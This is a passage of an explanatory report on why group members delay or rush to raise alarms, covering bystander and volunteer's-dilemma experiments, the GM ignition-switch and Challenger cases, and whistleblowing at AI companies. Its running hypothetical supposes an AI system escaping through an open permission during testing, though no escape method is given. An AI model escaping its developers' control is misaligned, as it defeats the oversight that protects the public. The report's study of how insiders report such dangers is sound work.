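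Direct questions can work if colleagues feel free to refuse. *Beat the bystander effect with minimal social pressure* advises people who organize volunteers never to ask "Will anyone do X?" They should name a person for the task and make clear that "no" is a fine response, or set a time limit for an open call. It also asks people who don't feel like helping to speak up if they are skeptical of the task. In a group that follows this advice, someone who thinks the log is faulty will say so within the hour, and others can then read less disagreement into silence.

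Learning that colleagues are worried may not be enough to make anyone act. In the 11-country climate survey, telling people the true level of agreement was largely ineffective. The estimated effect on their willingness to express their own opinion was small and positive, but its likely range included zero. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Inference in Social Influence* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to help victims of abusive relationships after hearing that others intervened than after hearing that others approved of intervening. But if one report is enough, people who hear that colleagues intend to report may leave it to them. A poll that finds six worried people should therefore end with one of them agreeing to write the report.

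### When asking is unsafe

Questions can reveal the employee's identity. A poll on the company's chat system leaves a record that managers may be able to read, and in a group of ten it may not be hard to guess who started it. Asking the engineer who left the permission open could prompt them to delete the evidence. If the log shows how the system escaped, even a careful question may spread an information hazard.

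Asking colleagues can also distort their answers. An employee who begins with "I think the system got out" may hear agreement from people who had no opinion before, and then mistake it for independent evidence. If the employee emails the whole team with every address visible, each person learns that the others know and can start waiting for someone else to act. According to Jarrett, Thomas and colleagues suggest that people who email requests for help choose between "cc" and "bcc" with this in mind.

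When asking about the log is too risky, the employee can sometimes ask a more general question. An outside tester may be able to say how often faulty permissions produce entries that look like an escape, without learning that the employee has seen one. If such faults occur every week, the assumed 10 percent chance of a false sign was too low, and the employee's own evidence was weaker than 7 to 1 even before accounting for any colleague's silence.

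## Whether people in groups hold back or rush in

An insider can infer more from colleagues' silence if worried people usually speak up. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have measured how often people do, mostly among students and strangers. They have studied holding back far more than rushing in, partly because the research began with a murder that 38 people had supposedly watched.

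### The 38 witnesses

Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, on March 13, 1964. Two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 neighbors had watched him attack her three times over more than half an hour, and that nobody phoned the police until she was dead. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) found the story in all ten popular psychology textbooks they examined for *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*.

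They also checked it against trial records and a local historian's research. Five neighbors testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, and none reported seeing a stabbing. One of the three shouted, and Moseley ran off. Genovese got up and walked unsteadily around the corner, out of their sight. Moseley attacked her again in a stairwell, where only one known witness could see them. That man telephoned a neighbor, who reportedly called the police and ran to help. Genovese was still alive when the police arrived. Decades later, other residents claimed that people had phoned the police after the first attack. In 2016 the newspaper called its reporting "flawed", according to Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect and Altruism*, a textbook chapter.

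Even with the correction, some witnesses are still to blame. The assistant district attorney at the time believed that many people had heard the screams, and said prosecutors kept two witnesses off the stand because their "horrible conduct" might distract the jury. But most of the neighbors knew much less than the story suggests. Anyone who heard the shout and then saw Genovese walk away might have thought the danger was over. One of the ten employees could make the same mistake after hearing that a colleague has already spoken to a manager.

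### A seizure over an intercom

The newspaper story led John Darley and Bibb Latané to test whether the presence of other people discourages helping. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they put 72 New York University students in separate rooms, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell somebody. The table gives the results for the women in the main comparison.

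| Who else the student thought was listening | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One other person | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four other people | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

This is the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when others are present than when alone. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to help.

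None of the students who had stayed silent for three minutes after the seizure went on to report it, although the experiment ran for six. This differs from the waiting game described earlier, in which people who have held out for a long time are as likely to speak as they were at the start.

They also seemed unaware that the presence of others was holding them back. Those in the larger groups told the researchers they knew other people were listening, but said it made no difference to them. An insider who feels sure they aren't waiting for a colleague to act could also be wrong.

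### Whether anybody helps

A victim needs help from only one bystander. Each bystander may be less willing to help in a larger group, but the group also has more people who might. Darley and Latané calculated how likely a victim would be to get help from a real group if each listener decided independently. Applied to the percentages in the table, their method gives an 85 percent chance of help with one listener, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five.

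So the fall in each person's willingness to help almost exactly canceled the gain from having more people. But groups were slower to help. By 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener had helped in about half of cases, while no one in a group of five would have helped.

Stalder (2008) complains in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* that later work has often treated the two questions as one. He returned to Latané and Steve Nida's 1981 review of more than 50 studies and corrected a small arithmetical error. When bystanders knew about one another but couldn't see or talk to each other, groups helped 89 percent of the time and lone individuals 82 percent. When bystanders could see or communicate with each other, the chance that someone helped didn't rise or fall with the number of people, and groups overall helped somewhat less often than lone individuals. In both settings, each person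 was less likely to help as the group grew.

Most of the "groups" in these studies contained only one real participant, so researchers had to calculate the group figures, as Darley and Latané did. The studies also differed in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the smoke-filled room experiment, in which participants saw others stay calm and concluded that nothing was wrong. Someone may be more likely to report a problem if ten employees read a log at separate desks than if they read it in a meeting where nobody looks alarmed.

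In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. On average, 16 bystanders were present and about four of them stepped in. Although most bystanders did nothing, at least one intervened in 91 percent of the conflicts. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10 percent.

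These figures need careful reading because camera operators chose what to record, and the researchers counted any attempt to calm things down, from a soothing gesture to dragging the aggressor away. Attempts can also fail, as when onlookers pleaded with the police officer who killed George Floyd but could not save Floyd. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025) points out that little research covers how bystanders coordinate in real emergencies, or why some interventions succeed and others don't.

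### Clear dangers and familiar people

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when a perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders weren't strangers. They argue that people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and are more shaken by it, so they are more likely to act.

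In an earlier experiment by Fischer, the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the danger was clearer. According to the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 percent of those who were alone went to help her, but only 6 percent of those sitting with another apparent participant did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

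If both people in each pair had behaved like the participants Fischer tested, adding a second bystander would have raised the woman's chance of getting help from 44 to 64 percent when she faced the large man, but lowered it from 50 to 12 percent when she faced the small man. A strange log entry is more like the case with the small man, because nobody can tell at a glance how bad it is.

Employees have the advantage of knowing one another. In *The Responsive Bystander*, Levine and Crowther (2008) found that when people were given a scenario involving street violence, larger groups discouraged intervention among strangers but encouraged it among friends. A close-knit team might therefore be more willing to speak up than a group of strangers, although its members may also be friends with whoever caused the problem.

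People's statements about what they would do are a weaker guide than their behavior. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024) describes a scenario study in Spain in which 806 people imagined being the only witness to an assault and 752 imagined being one of several. Those who imagined other witnesses rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower, at 5.14 points instead of 5.45. The two groups' stated willingness to call the police barely differed, at 5.91 and 6.01. Other witnesses may really make little difference, or people may describe themselves as braver than they are. The same uncertainty would affect a poll that asks colleagues whether they would report a danger if nobody else did.

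### The volunteer's dilemma for money

Bystanders in an emergency may hold back because they are confused, embarrassed or frightened, or because they hope someone else will act. In laboratory versions of the volunteer's dilemma, researchers remove most of the confusion by telling everyone what volunteering costs, what it achieves and how many others could do it.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes two of the main earlier tests. In 1995 Axel Franzen gave 203 people a questionnaire in which each had between 1 and 100 partners. They volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts, and the rate didn't fall steadily as groups grew. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 on groups of 2 to 12 people who played 20 times. As predicted, each person volunteered less in a larger group. But contrary to the prediction, larger groups were more likely to have at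 least one volunteer.

Kopányi-Peuker's own experiment had 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each played only once. If anyone in a group volunteered, everyone in the group received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. The table compares the results with the symmetric equilibrium.

| Group size and cost | Each person volunteers: predicted | Actual | Somebody volunteers: predicted | Actual |
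|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, €5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| 3 people, €8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| 15 people, €5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | All 6 groups |
| 15 people, €8 | 2% | 11% | 21% | All 6 groups |
| About 100 people, €5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | The only group |
| About 100 people, €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 20% | The only group |

When volunteering costs €5, the predictions are good for groups of three and very poor for groups of a hundred. Raising the cost from €5 to €8 reduced volunteering in groups of three but had no clear effect in larger groups. The problem in large groups was that more people volunteered than were needed. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided.

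*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment that added a victim and time pressure to the dilemma. Eighty people in Copenhagen took part as bystanders or victims. Each victim began with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders acted alone or in groups of two or four, and each chose in advance how long to wait for someone else to help.

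| Bystanders | Each chose to help at once | Each chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Having company mostly affected when people helped. They usually still intended to help, but only after giving the others a chance to go first. Campos-Mercade takes this as evidence that they were behaving strategically, because people who simply felt less responsible would have been more likely to refuse altogether. A victim with four possible helpers was less likely to get help in the first second than a victim with one, but much more likely to get it eventually.

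A field experiment found no effect of group size. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, hired people through an online labor market to rate user comments for hate speech. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. After the first batch, the researchers offered everybody on a team a €0.90 bonus if at least one member rated a second batch. Of the more than 2,000 workers who made a decision, between 51 and 55 percent volunteered at each team size (3, 30 or 300 members). Workers whose bonus depended only on their own effort were more likely to do the extra work, so the team members did understand that they could rely on others.

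### Why somebody usually volunteers

When volunteering costs half the benefit, a group of 100 would fail half the time if each person volunteered about 0.7 percent of the time. Real people don't hold back nearly that much. In Kopányi-Peuker's €5 games, the rate of volunteering fell from 31 percent in groups of three to about 20 percent in groups of fifteen, and stayed there in larger groups. If 100 people each volunteer 20 percent of the time, the chance that nobody does is about one in five billion.

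The equilibrium also assumes that everybody is alike, but Campos-Mercade found that about 30 percent of his participants never helped, however many other bystanders there were. If the other 70 percent eventually help, a victim goes without help only when every bystander is someone who never helps. That happens 30 percent of the time with one bystander, 9 percent with two and less than 1 percent with four, which is close to what he observed.

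Goeree and his coauthors instead assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, so somebody in a large group is likely to volunteer by mistake. Campos-Mercade doubts that mistakes explain his results, because most people who were alone with a victim chose either to help at once or never to help, as someone with a clear preference would. Ginzburg shows that even among people who make the same choices, a larger group can do better or worse if volunteering takes effort and doesn't always succeed.

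People's expectations of each other also affect whether they volunteer, in a way the game doesn't predict. Online workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, although they had less reason to. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these workers didn't want to look selfish, either to the employer or to themselves.

But people's choices could also shape what they expect of others. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) found in studies with more than 1,000 participants that people tend to expect others to choose as they do. In one study, 250 Swiss students imagined a game in which a volunteer receives one electric shock, but each player receives two if neither volunteers. When the other player was somebody very close to them, 87 percent volunteered, compared with 68 percent when it was a superficial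 acquaintance. Both figures are well above the 50 percent that the equilibrium predicts for selfish players.

If employees also project their own choices onto others, someone who has decided to keep quiet will probably expect colleagues to keep quiet too. In the volunteer's dilemma, a person has the strongest reason to speak when they expect everyone else to keep quiet.

### Testing the curse

Far fewer experiments have looked at whether people rush in. The most direct test is in *It Only Takes One*, the paper by Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues that discusses horsepox. Their participants shared a goal but had different information about whether a step would further it, and any one of them could impose that step on everyone. Some participants played economic games, while others, including doctors, judges, policymakers and AI researchers, responded to imagined scenarios.

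Overall, people acted too often. They went ahead when their own information slightly favored acting, even though others might have known better. They also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made some hold back. This reluctance offset the unilateralist's curse most when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

Cox (2014), in *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, studied the reasoning people would need in order to avoid the curse. Five players each received a private clue about the value of a project and decided whether to pay to join it. In one version the project went ahead only if at least four people joined, and in another only if no more than two did.

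A simplified example shows why the rule should matter. Suppose the project's value is the average of five clues, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and joining costs 45. A player whose clue is 70, ignoring what the others might do, expects the other four clues to average 50. The project should then be worth 54, so joining seems worthwhile. Now suppose the others join only if their clues are above 60.

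- If the project goes ahead only when all the others join, their clues must average about 80, and the project is worth about 78.
- If it goes ahead only when none of them joins, their clues must average about 30, and the project is worth about 38, less than it costs.

The second case has the structure of the curse. People who took the others' clues into account would join much more readily in the first case than in the second, but Cox's participants behaved much the same under both rules. They also behaved no differently in a further version where other people's clues contained no useful information, as if they hadn't considered what the others might know.

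The experiment is limited evidence for the curse. Only those who joined gained or lost anything, so nobody could impose a mistake on the rest. Participants also departed from the predicted behavior in the version where other people's information was irrelevant, so neglecting that information can't have been their only error.

People respond to information they can see. Cox cites experiments in which uninformed people watched an informed person contribute first and took the contribution as a clue. But people find it hard to draw conclusions from choices they have to imagine. Bostrom and colleagues' test for the curse requires this kind of reasoning, and few people are likely to apply it without a reminder.

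Telling people directly works better, even when they have a reason to exaggerate. Cox, de Geest and colleagues (2026), in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, put 189 participants in groups of 3, 7 and 21. Each received a clue, correct 70 percent of the time, about whether the return on contributions to a shared account was high enough to benefit the group. In most sessions they could also send one another a message saying "High" or "Low". Each person gained most if the others contributed, so everyone had a motive to say "High" whatever their clue.

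If everybody had told the truth, the majority of clues would have been right 78 percent of the time in a group of 3, 87 percent in a group of 7 and 97 percent in a group of 21. People lied somewhat more often in the larger groups, but messages still improved decisions at every size, and helped most in the larger groups. Employees of an AI company might be tempted to understate a danger rather than exaggerate it, but the experiment suggests that asking colleagues can be worthwhile even if they aren't always honest.

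### From students to engineers

The finding that complete failure is rare in groups depends on some people being willing to act. A participant in an experiment risks a few euros, while an insider may risk a career, which could deter nearly everyone. If each of ten employees has a 30 percent chance of speaking, independently of the others, all ten stay silent only 3 percent of the time. If each has a 10 percent chance, they all stay silent 35 percent of the time, and at 2 percent, 82 percent of the time. The experiments don't show which chance of speaking is closest to the truth inside an AI company.

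They also make volunteering more effective than it is likely to be at work, where a manager can ignore a report.

The evidence on unclear dangers probably applies best to AI insiders. People held back most when they couldn't easily judge how serious something was and could see others doing nothing. Engineers puzzling over a log in a shared office are often in that position. They have more time than a student listening to someone have a seizure, so they can investigate more, but they can also put it off longer.

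The evidence on rushing in is more relevant to AI insiders, because Lewis, Allen and colleagues included AI researchers among their participants. But the participants responded to a scenario, without facing an angry manager or a lawyer's letter, so the study is better evidence of how insiders might judge a danger than of whether they would act on that judgment. Real insiders could be just as overconfident in their reading of a log and still say nothing.

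A deadline may prompt some of the ten employees to speak up. In a 2017 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes for one person to make an investment that benefited all three. About 84 percent of the groups got a volunteer, and in two-thirds of those cases the volunteer waited until the last moments. If the employees behave similarly, a warning about a system due to ship in 30 weeks may arrive in week 29, leaving little time to check whether the log was faulty. If the danger builds up slowly and has no launch date, they have no deadline to prompt them.

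## Why warnings inside organisations come late

In laboratory groups, someone usually volunteers within minutes, but a warning at work can come years late, or only after people have died. The delay may not be a volunteer's dilemma, even when many colleagues knew something and nobody acted.

Suppose the system in the ten employees' test did escape, and the board found out only a year later. All ten may have known, each waiting for another to report it. They may have seen the log and doubted that it meant anything. One may have told a manager in the first week, and the manager shipped the system anyway. Or one employee may have had the log while another knew about the open permission, and neither knew enough to be worried.

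These delays need different remedies. If the employees were waiting for one another, naming one person to report might have been enough. Employees who doubted the danger needed better evidence. The employee whose manager said no needed someone else to go to, and the two who each had half the information needed a reason to share it. The records of two disasters are detailed enough to distinguish such causes.

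### The ignition switch at General Motors

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling older small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then shut off, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags lost power, so they might not open in a crash. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where this may have happened. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a later figure of 124 confirmed deaths.

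The first of these cars went on sale in 2002. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes his verdict: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), a hearing transcript, quotes his report on two habits that witnesses described. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was somebody else's. In the "GM nod", everyone agreed to a plan but left the room with no intention of carrying it out.

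For most of those years, the people involved didn't agree that there was a danger, so the case fits the volunteer's dilemma less well than it seems to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) contains the best dated record, a statement of facts that GM admitted were true when it settled criminal charges.

| Period | Who knew what | Main cause of delay | What an earlier alarm needed |
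|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | The switch engineer knew the key turned too easily | Very few people had the key fact | A second person to check substandard parts |
| 2004–2005 | Many staff knew the cars stalled, but the engineers deciding what to do didn't think of the airbags | Doubt about the danger, and managers who overrode an objection | Somebody who knew what powered the airbags |
| 2007–2011 | Some staff tracked airbag failures, while others knew about the switch | Nobody put the pieces together | Somebody to compare the two sets of records |
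| Spring 2012–February 2014 | Investigators, lawyers and the safety director knew the switch could disable airbags | Waiting for experts, a remedy and other departments | Somebody to start the formal recall process |

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it in 2002 although it had repeatedly failed the supplier's tests. Valukas's team interviewed hundreds of witnesses and found nobody else who knew, according to Fortune (2014), but GM later admitted that "certain GM engineers" had known before production that the key could slip. Either way, the people investigating the Cobalt didn't learn until 2013 that the switch was below specification, Valukas told the Senate (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

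The stalling, by contrast, was well known. Customers and journalists who drove the car complained about it. In June 2005 two GM safety executives tried a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could switch it off. But GM staff saw this as "annoying but not particularly problematic", in Valukas's words, quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). So they judged possible fixes by cost, and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

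The engineers making these decisions hadn't realized that the airbags would fail, though some of their colleagues had understood since 2001 that turning the key off would cut power to the airbag controls. GM had a committee for catching such connections. Valukas explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that its members came from across the vehicle's systems so that they could recognize when a problem in one affected another. The committee considered the switch in March 2005, but the engineers still missed the connection.

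At least two people spoke up in 2005. The Cobalt's performance manager thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes might be dangerous and wanted a fix whatever it cost, but his colleagues decided otherwise. In October another employee was driving a different GM model home when it hit a pothole and shut off. In an email, she called this a serious safety problem and added, "I am thinking big recall." GM recalled that model nearly nine years later.

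Doubting the danger was also convenient. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. The bulletin offered a small key insert to customers who complained, and only about 430 received one.

Outsiders connected the switch to the airbags before GM did. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer, reporting on a crash that killed two teenagers, noted that the key's position had apparently stopped the airbags from opening. A university report on the same crash gave the same explanation and cited GM's own bulletin. That spring a GM engineer began tracking similar crashes. But DeGiorgio had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so investigators couldn't see why only the older cars were failing. An investigator for a dead driver's family eventually discovered the change by taking two switches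 apart and comparing them.

### Twenty months of waiting

In the spring of 2012, GM engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They measured the force with fishing scales. The next day, one of them told his boss that the switch was probably disabling the airbags, and the boss told a senior investigator and a company lawyer the same day. Tests with better equipment confirmed in May that the switches were weak, but GM did not tell the regulator until about 20 months later.

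This period comes closest to a volunteer's dilemma. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why GM hadn't recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues said the engineers were working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. In 2013 DeGiorgio compared the old and new switches himself and, by his account, told two supervisors, who advised him to leave the matter to the legal department. The investigator on the case paused his own work to wait for an outside expert, who then confirmed what people at GM had already learned.

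The volunteer's dilemma assumes that one person's act is enough, but GM's staff couldn't report a safety defect to the regulator on the company's behalf until a committee of three vice presidents had decided that one existed. Some employees also had practical reasons for delay, such as wanting to have enough replacement parts before telling drivers that their cars were unsafe. The investigators could still have placed the switch in the first stage of the recall process, as they had promptly done in 2005, when they thought the problem was minor.

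GM told the regulator that in 2012 it took an average of 84 days to go from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall. At that pace, the May tests would have led to a recall of the Cobalt by about mid-August. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a 2007 Cobalt whose airbag didn't open. A recall in August would have given him ten months to get the switch replaced, though he might not have brought the car in.

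Valukas told Congress he had found nobody who deliberately withheld information about the Cobalt that they considered a safety matter. GM had hired him, and his firm later acted for the company in the criminal case. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) objects that his report left out evidence that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the letter is right, honest doubt explains less of the delay in 2005 than Valukas thought. GM admitted that its safety director knew of the danger from the spring of 2012, so doubt explains very little of the delay after that.

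### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and cold stiffened the rubber. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the day before the launch almost hour by hour.

Robert Ebeling, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, heard the cold forecast and called colleagues together at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time. That evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. If ten people had each been deciding alone whether to speak up or wait for someone else to do it, the warning might have taken far longer.

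One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another argued that the data didn't support it. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. Thiokol's senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that they had been trying to prove the rocket wouldn't work, when normally they had to show that it would.

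When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked for any further comments, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly said he had done all he could and accepted that managers had the right to decide, so the silence wasn't necessarily ten engineers each hoping that another would object. Ebeling may be a better example of waiting for someone else to speak. According to the Online Ethics Center, he agreed with Boisjoly and Thompson but didn't confront management that night, and ten years later he felt he should have done more.

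The objection also never reached the people who could have acted on it. Four top officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they hadn't known about it. A NASA manager in Alabama had suggested telling the shuttle program's director, but another manager decided against it. Late that night, two managers from the teleconference phoned the program director about the ships that recover the boosters but didn't mention the O-rings. One of them testified that the O-ring question was for managers at his level to resolve, and that they had resolved it.

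The engineers had already spoken up. The record mainly suggests that managers overruled them and that their warning was then not passed on. The engineers needed a way past those managers, perhaps a single call to the launch director, who testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

The problem was also much older than that night. In an earlier memo, Boisjoly had warned of "losing a flight". NASA's booster manager had placed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 because of damage to the seals, then waived it six times in a row without the top launch officials knowing. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

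### One insider or two

Neither case can show whether people would have spoken sooner if fewer of their colleagues had known. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, using a game in which one player divided a pot of money among the others. Only that player and one or two insiders knew the pot's size. The insiders could pay to reveal it to the outsiders, who could reject an offer that looked unfair.

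When the pot was small, insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, because outsiders might otherwise turn down a reasonable offer. When it was large, insiders could gain nothing by revealing its size, so only concern for the outsiders could explain doing so.

| | Insiders who reported when nobody else could | When a second insider could also report |
|---|---|---|
| Small pot | Close to 60% | No significant drop |
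| Large pot | Close to 60% | 20% |

If two insiders each report 20 percent of the time, independently, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one does. The outsiders would therefore have been better off with a single insider, who reported nearly 60 percent of the time. With the small pot, a second insider didn't deter reporting, and two insiders who each reported 60 percent of the time would have informed the outsiders in 84 percent of cases. Hillenbrand and colleagues' online workers, who also stood to gain from volunteering, weren't deterred by a larger team either.

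*Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, concludes that policymakers should make sure potential whistleblowers expect their own group to benefit, and needn't worry about insiders leaving the job to one another. An AI insider warning about harm to strangers is closer to the large-pot case, where insiders did leave it to one another. An insider who thinks a hidden danger will eventually ruin the company has a more selfish reason to speak. But the experiment compared only one insider with two, and the insiders knew the size of the pot for certain, so it is a weak guide to what ten people will do about an ambiguous log.

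### The silences nobody investigates

Inquiries start from a disaster and work backward, so they rarely examine the warnings that people were right not to give. Suppose a company's employees have 1,000 worries, of which 20 concern real dangers. They keep quiet about half of the real dangers and 90 percent of the rest, or 892 worries in all, and 10 of these end in disaster. Inquiries into those 10 would each find that somebody should have spoken, although about 99 percent of the worries kept quiet concerned nothing dangerous. The 10 disasters may still do more harm than the 882 false alarms would have done, but nobody can establish this by studying only the disasters.

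Searching records after a disaster also turns up warnings that were hard to pick out beforehand. Valukas's team collected more than 41 million documents, and in that many, somebody will probably have predicted almost anything that later went wrong. The "big recall" email looks like foresight, but nobody has counted how many GM employees predicted recalls that proved unnecessary.

The Challenger engineers' case also looked weaker before the launch than it does now. When NASA asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he couldn't. Somebody pointed out that hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold wasn't the only cause of leaks. A NASA official testified that the argument was much like those before many earlier flights. If Challenger had landed safely, people might have remembered the engineers, if at all, for a false alarm that nearly delayed the launch.

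Hindsight makes GM's failures of 2005 look more obvious than those of 2012. In 2005 even the regulator agreed that stalling wasn't always a safety defect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes how the regulator later missed the problem in its own data. Still, some people saw the danger at the time. A Cleveland newspaper called it "pretty funny" to hear anyone pretend that accidentally turning off the engine wasn't a safety issue.

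GM's handling of other defects is a fairer comparison for the later delay. In 2012, problems at the company were under investigation for an average of 33 days before entering the formal recall process, compared with about 804 days for the ignition switch. GM prepared that average to reassure its regulator, and the figure covers only problems that ended in recalls, so it leaves out concerns that GM's engineers investigated and rightly dropped.

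## What speaking costs an AI insider, and what the law changes

How much an insider would lose by raising an alarm affects both the volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse. In Diekmann's game with ten people, halving what a volunteer loses from 80 to 40 percent of the benefit cuts the chance that everyone stays silent from 78 to 36 percent. But a law that makes speaking safer may also produce more false alarms.

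### Two million dollars for a signature

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms. The Information reports that the company has since removed the policy, and that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate.

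William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate committee that anyone who signed the agreement had to avoid criticizing the company and keep the agreement secret, the San Francisco Public Press reports. The secrecy made former employees' silence even harder to interpret, because a current employee who saw colleagues leave without complaint might conclude that they had nothing to complain about.

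Insiders who speak out risk more than their shares. Few companies train the most powerful models, so a researcher who leaves one on bad terms has few similar employers left. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested a colleague's dismissal, and she later said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again. In the San Francisco area, spouses often both work in AI, so one person's report can put two careers at risk. Someone whose visa depends on the job may also have to leave the country if fired.

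How much a whistleblower loses by speaking out varies widely. The AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed the best-known open letter have continued their careers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, while some who exposed Meta faced years of unemployment. An engineer with no shares and a standing job offer from a university has much less to lose than a colleague with a mortgage and a work visa, even if both have seen the same evidence.

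### The right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

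- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't take away people's earned shares for such criticism.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

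The last commitment is the hardest for an employer to accept, because one employee could decide that the other channels had failed and publish on everyone's behalf, which risks the unilateralist's curse. The second commitment would reduce the need to publish, since a board or regulator could check the claim first.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI reported that it also had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. But publishing a policy doesn't make it trustworthy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend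 the company. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

### When both sides explain a dismissal

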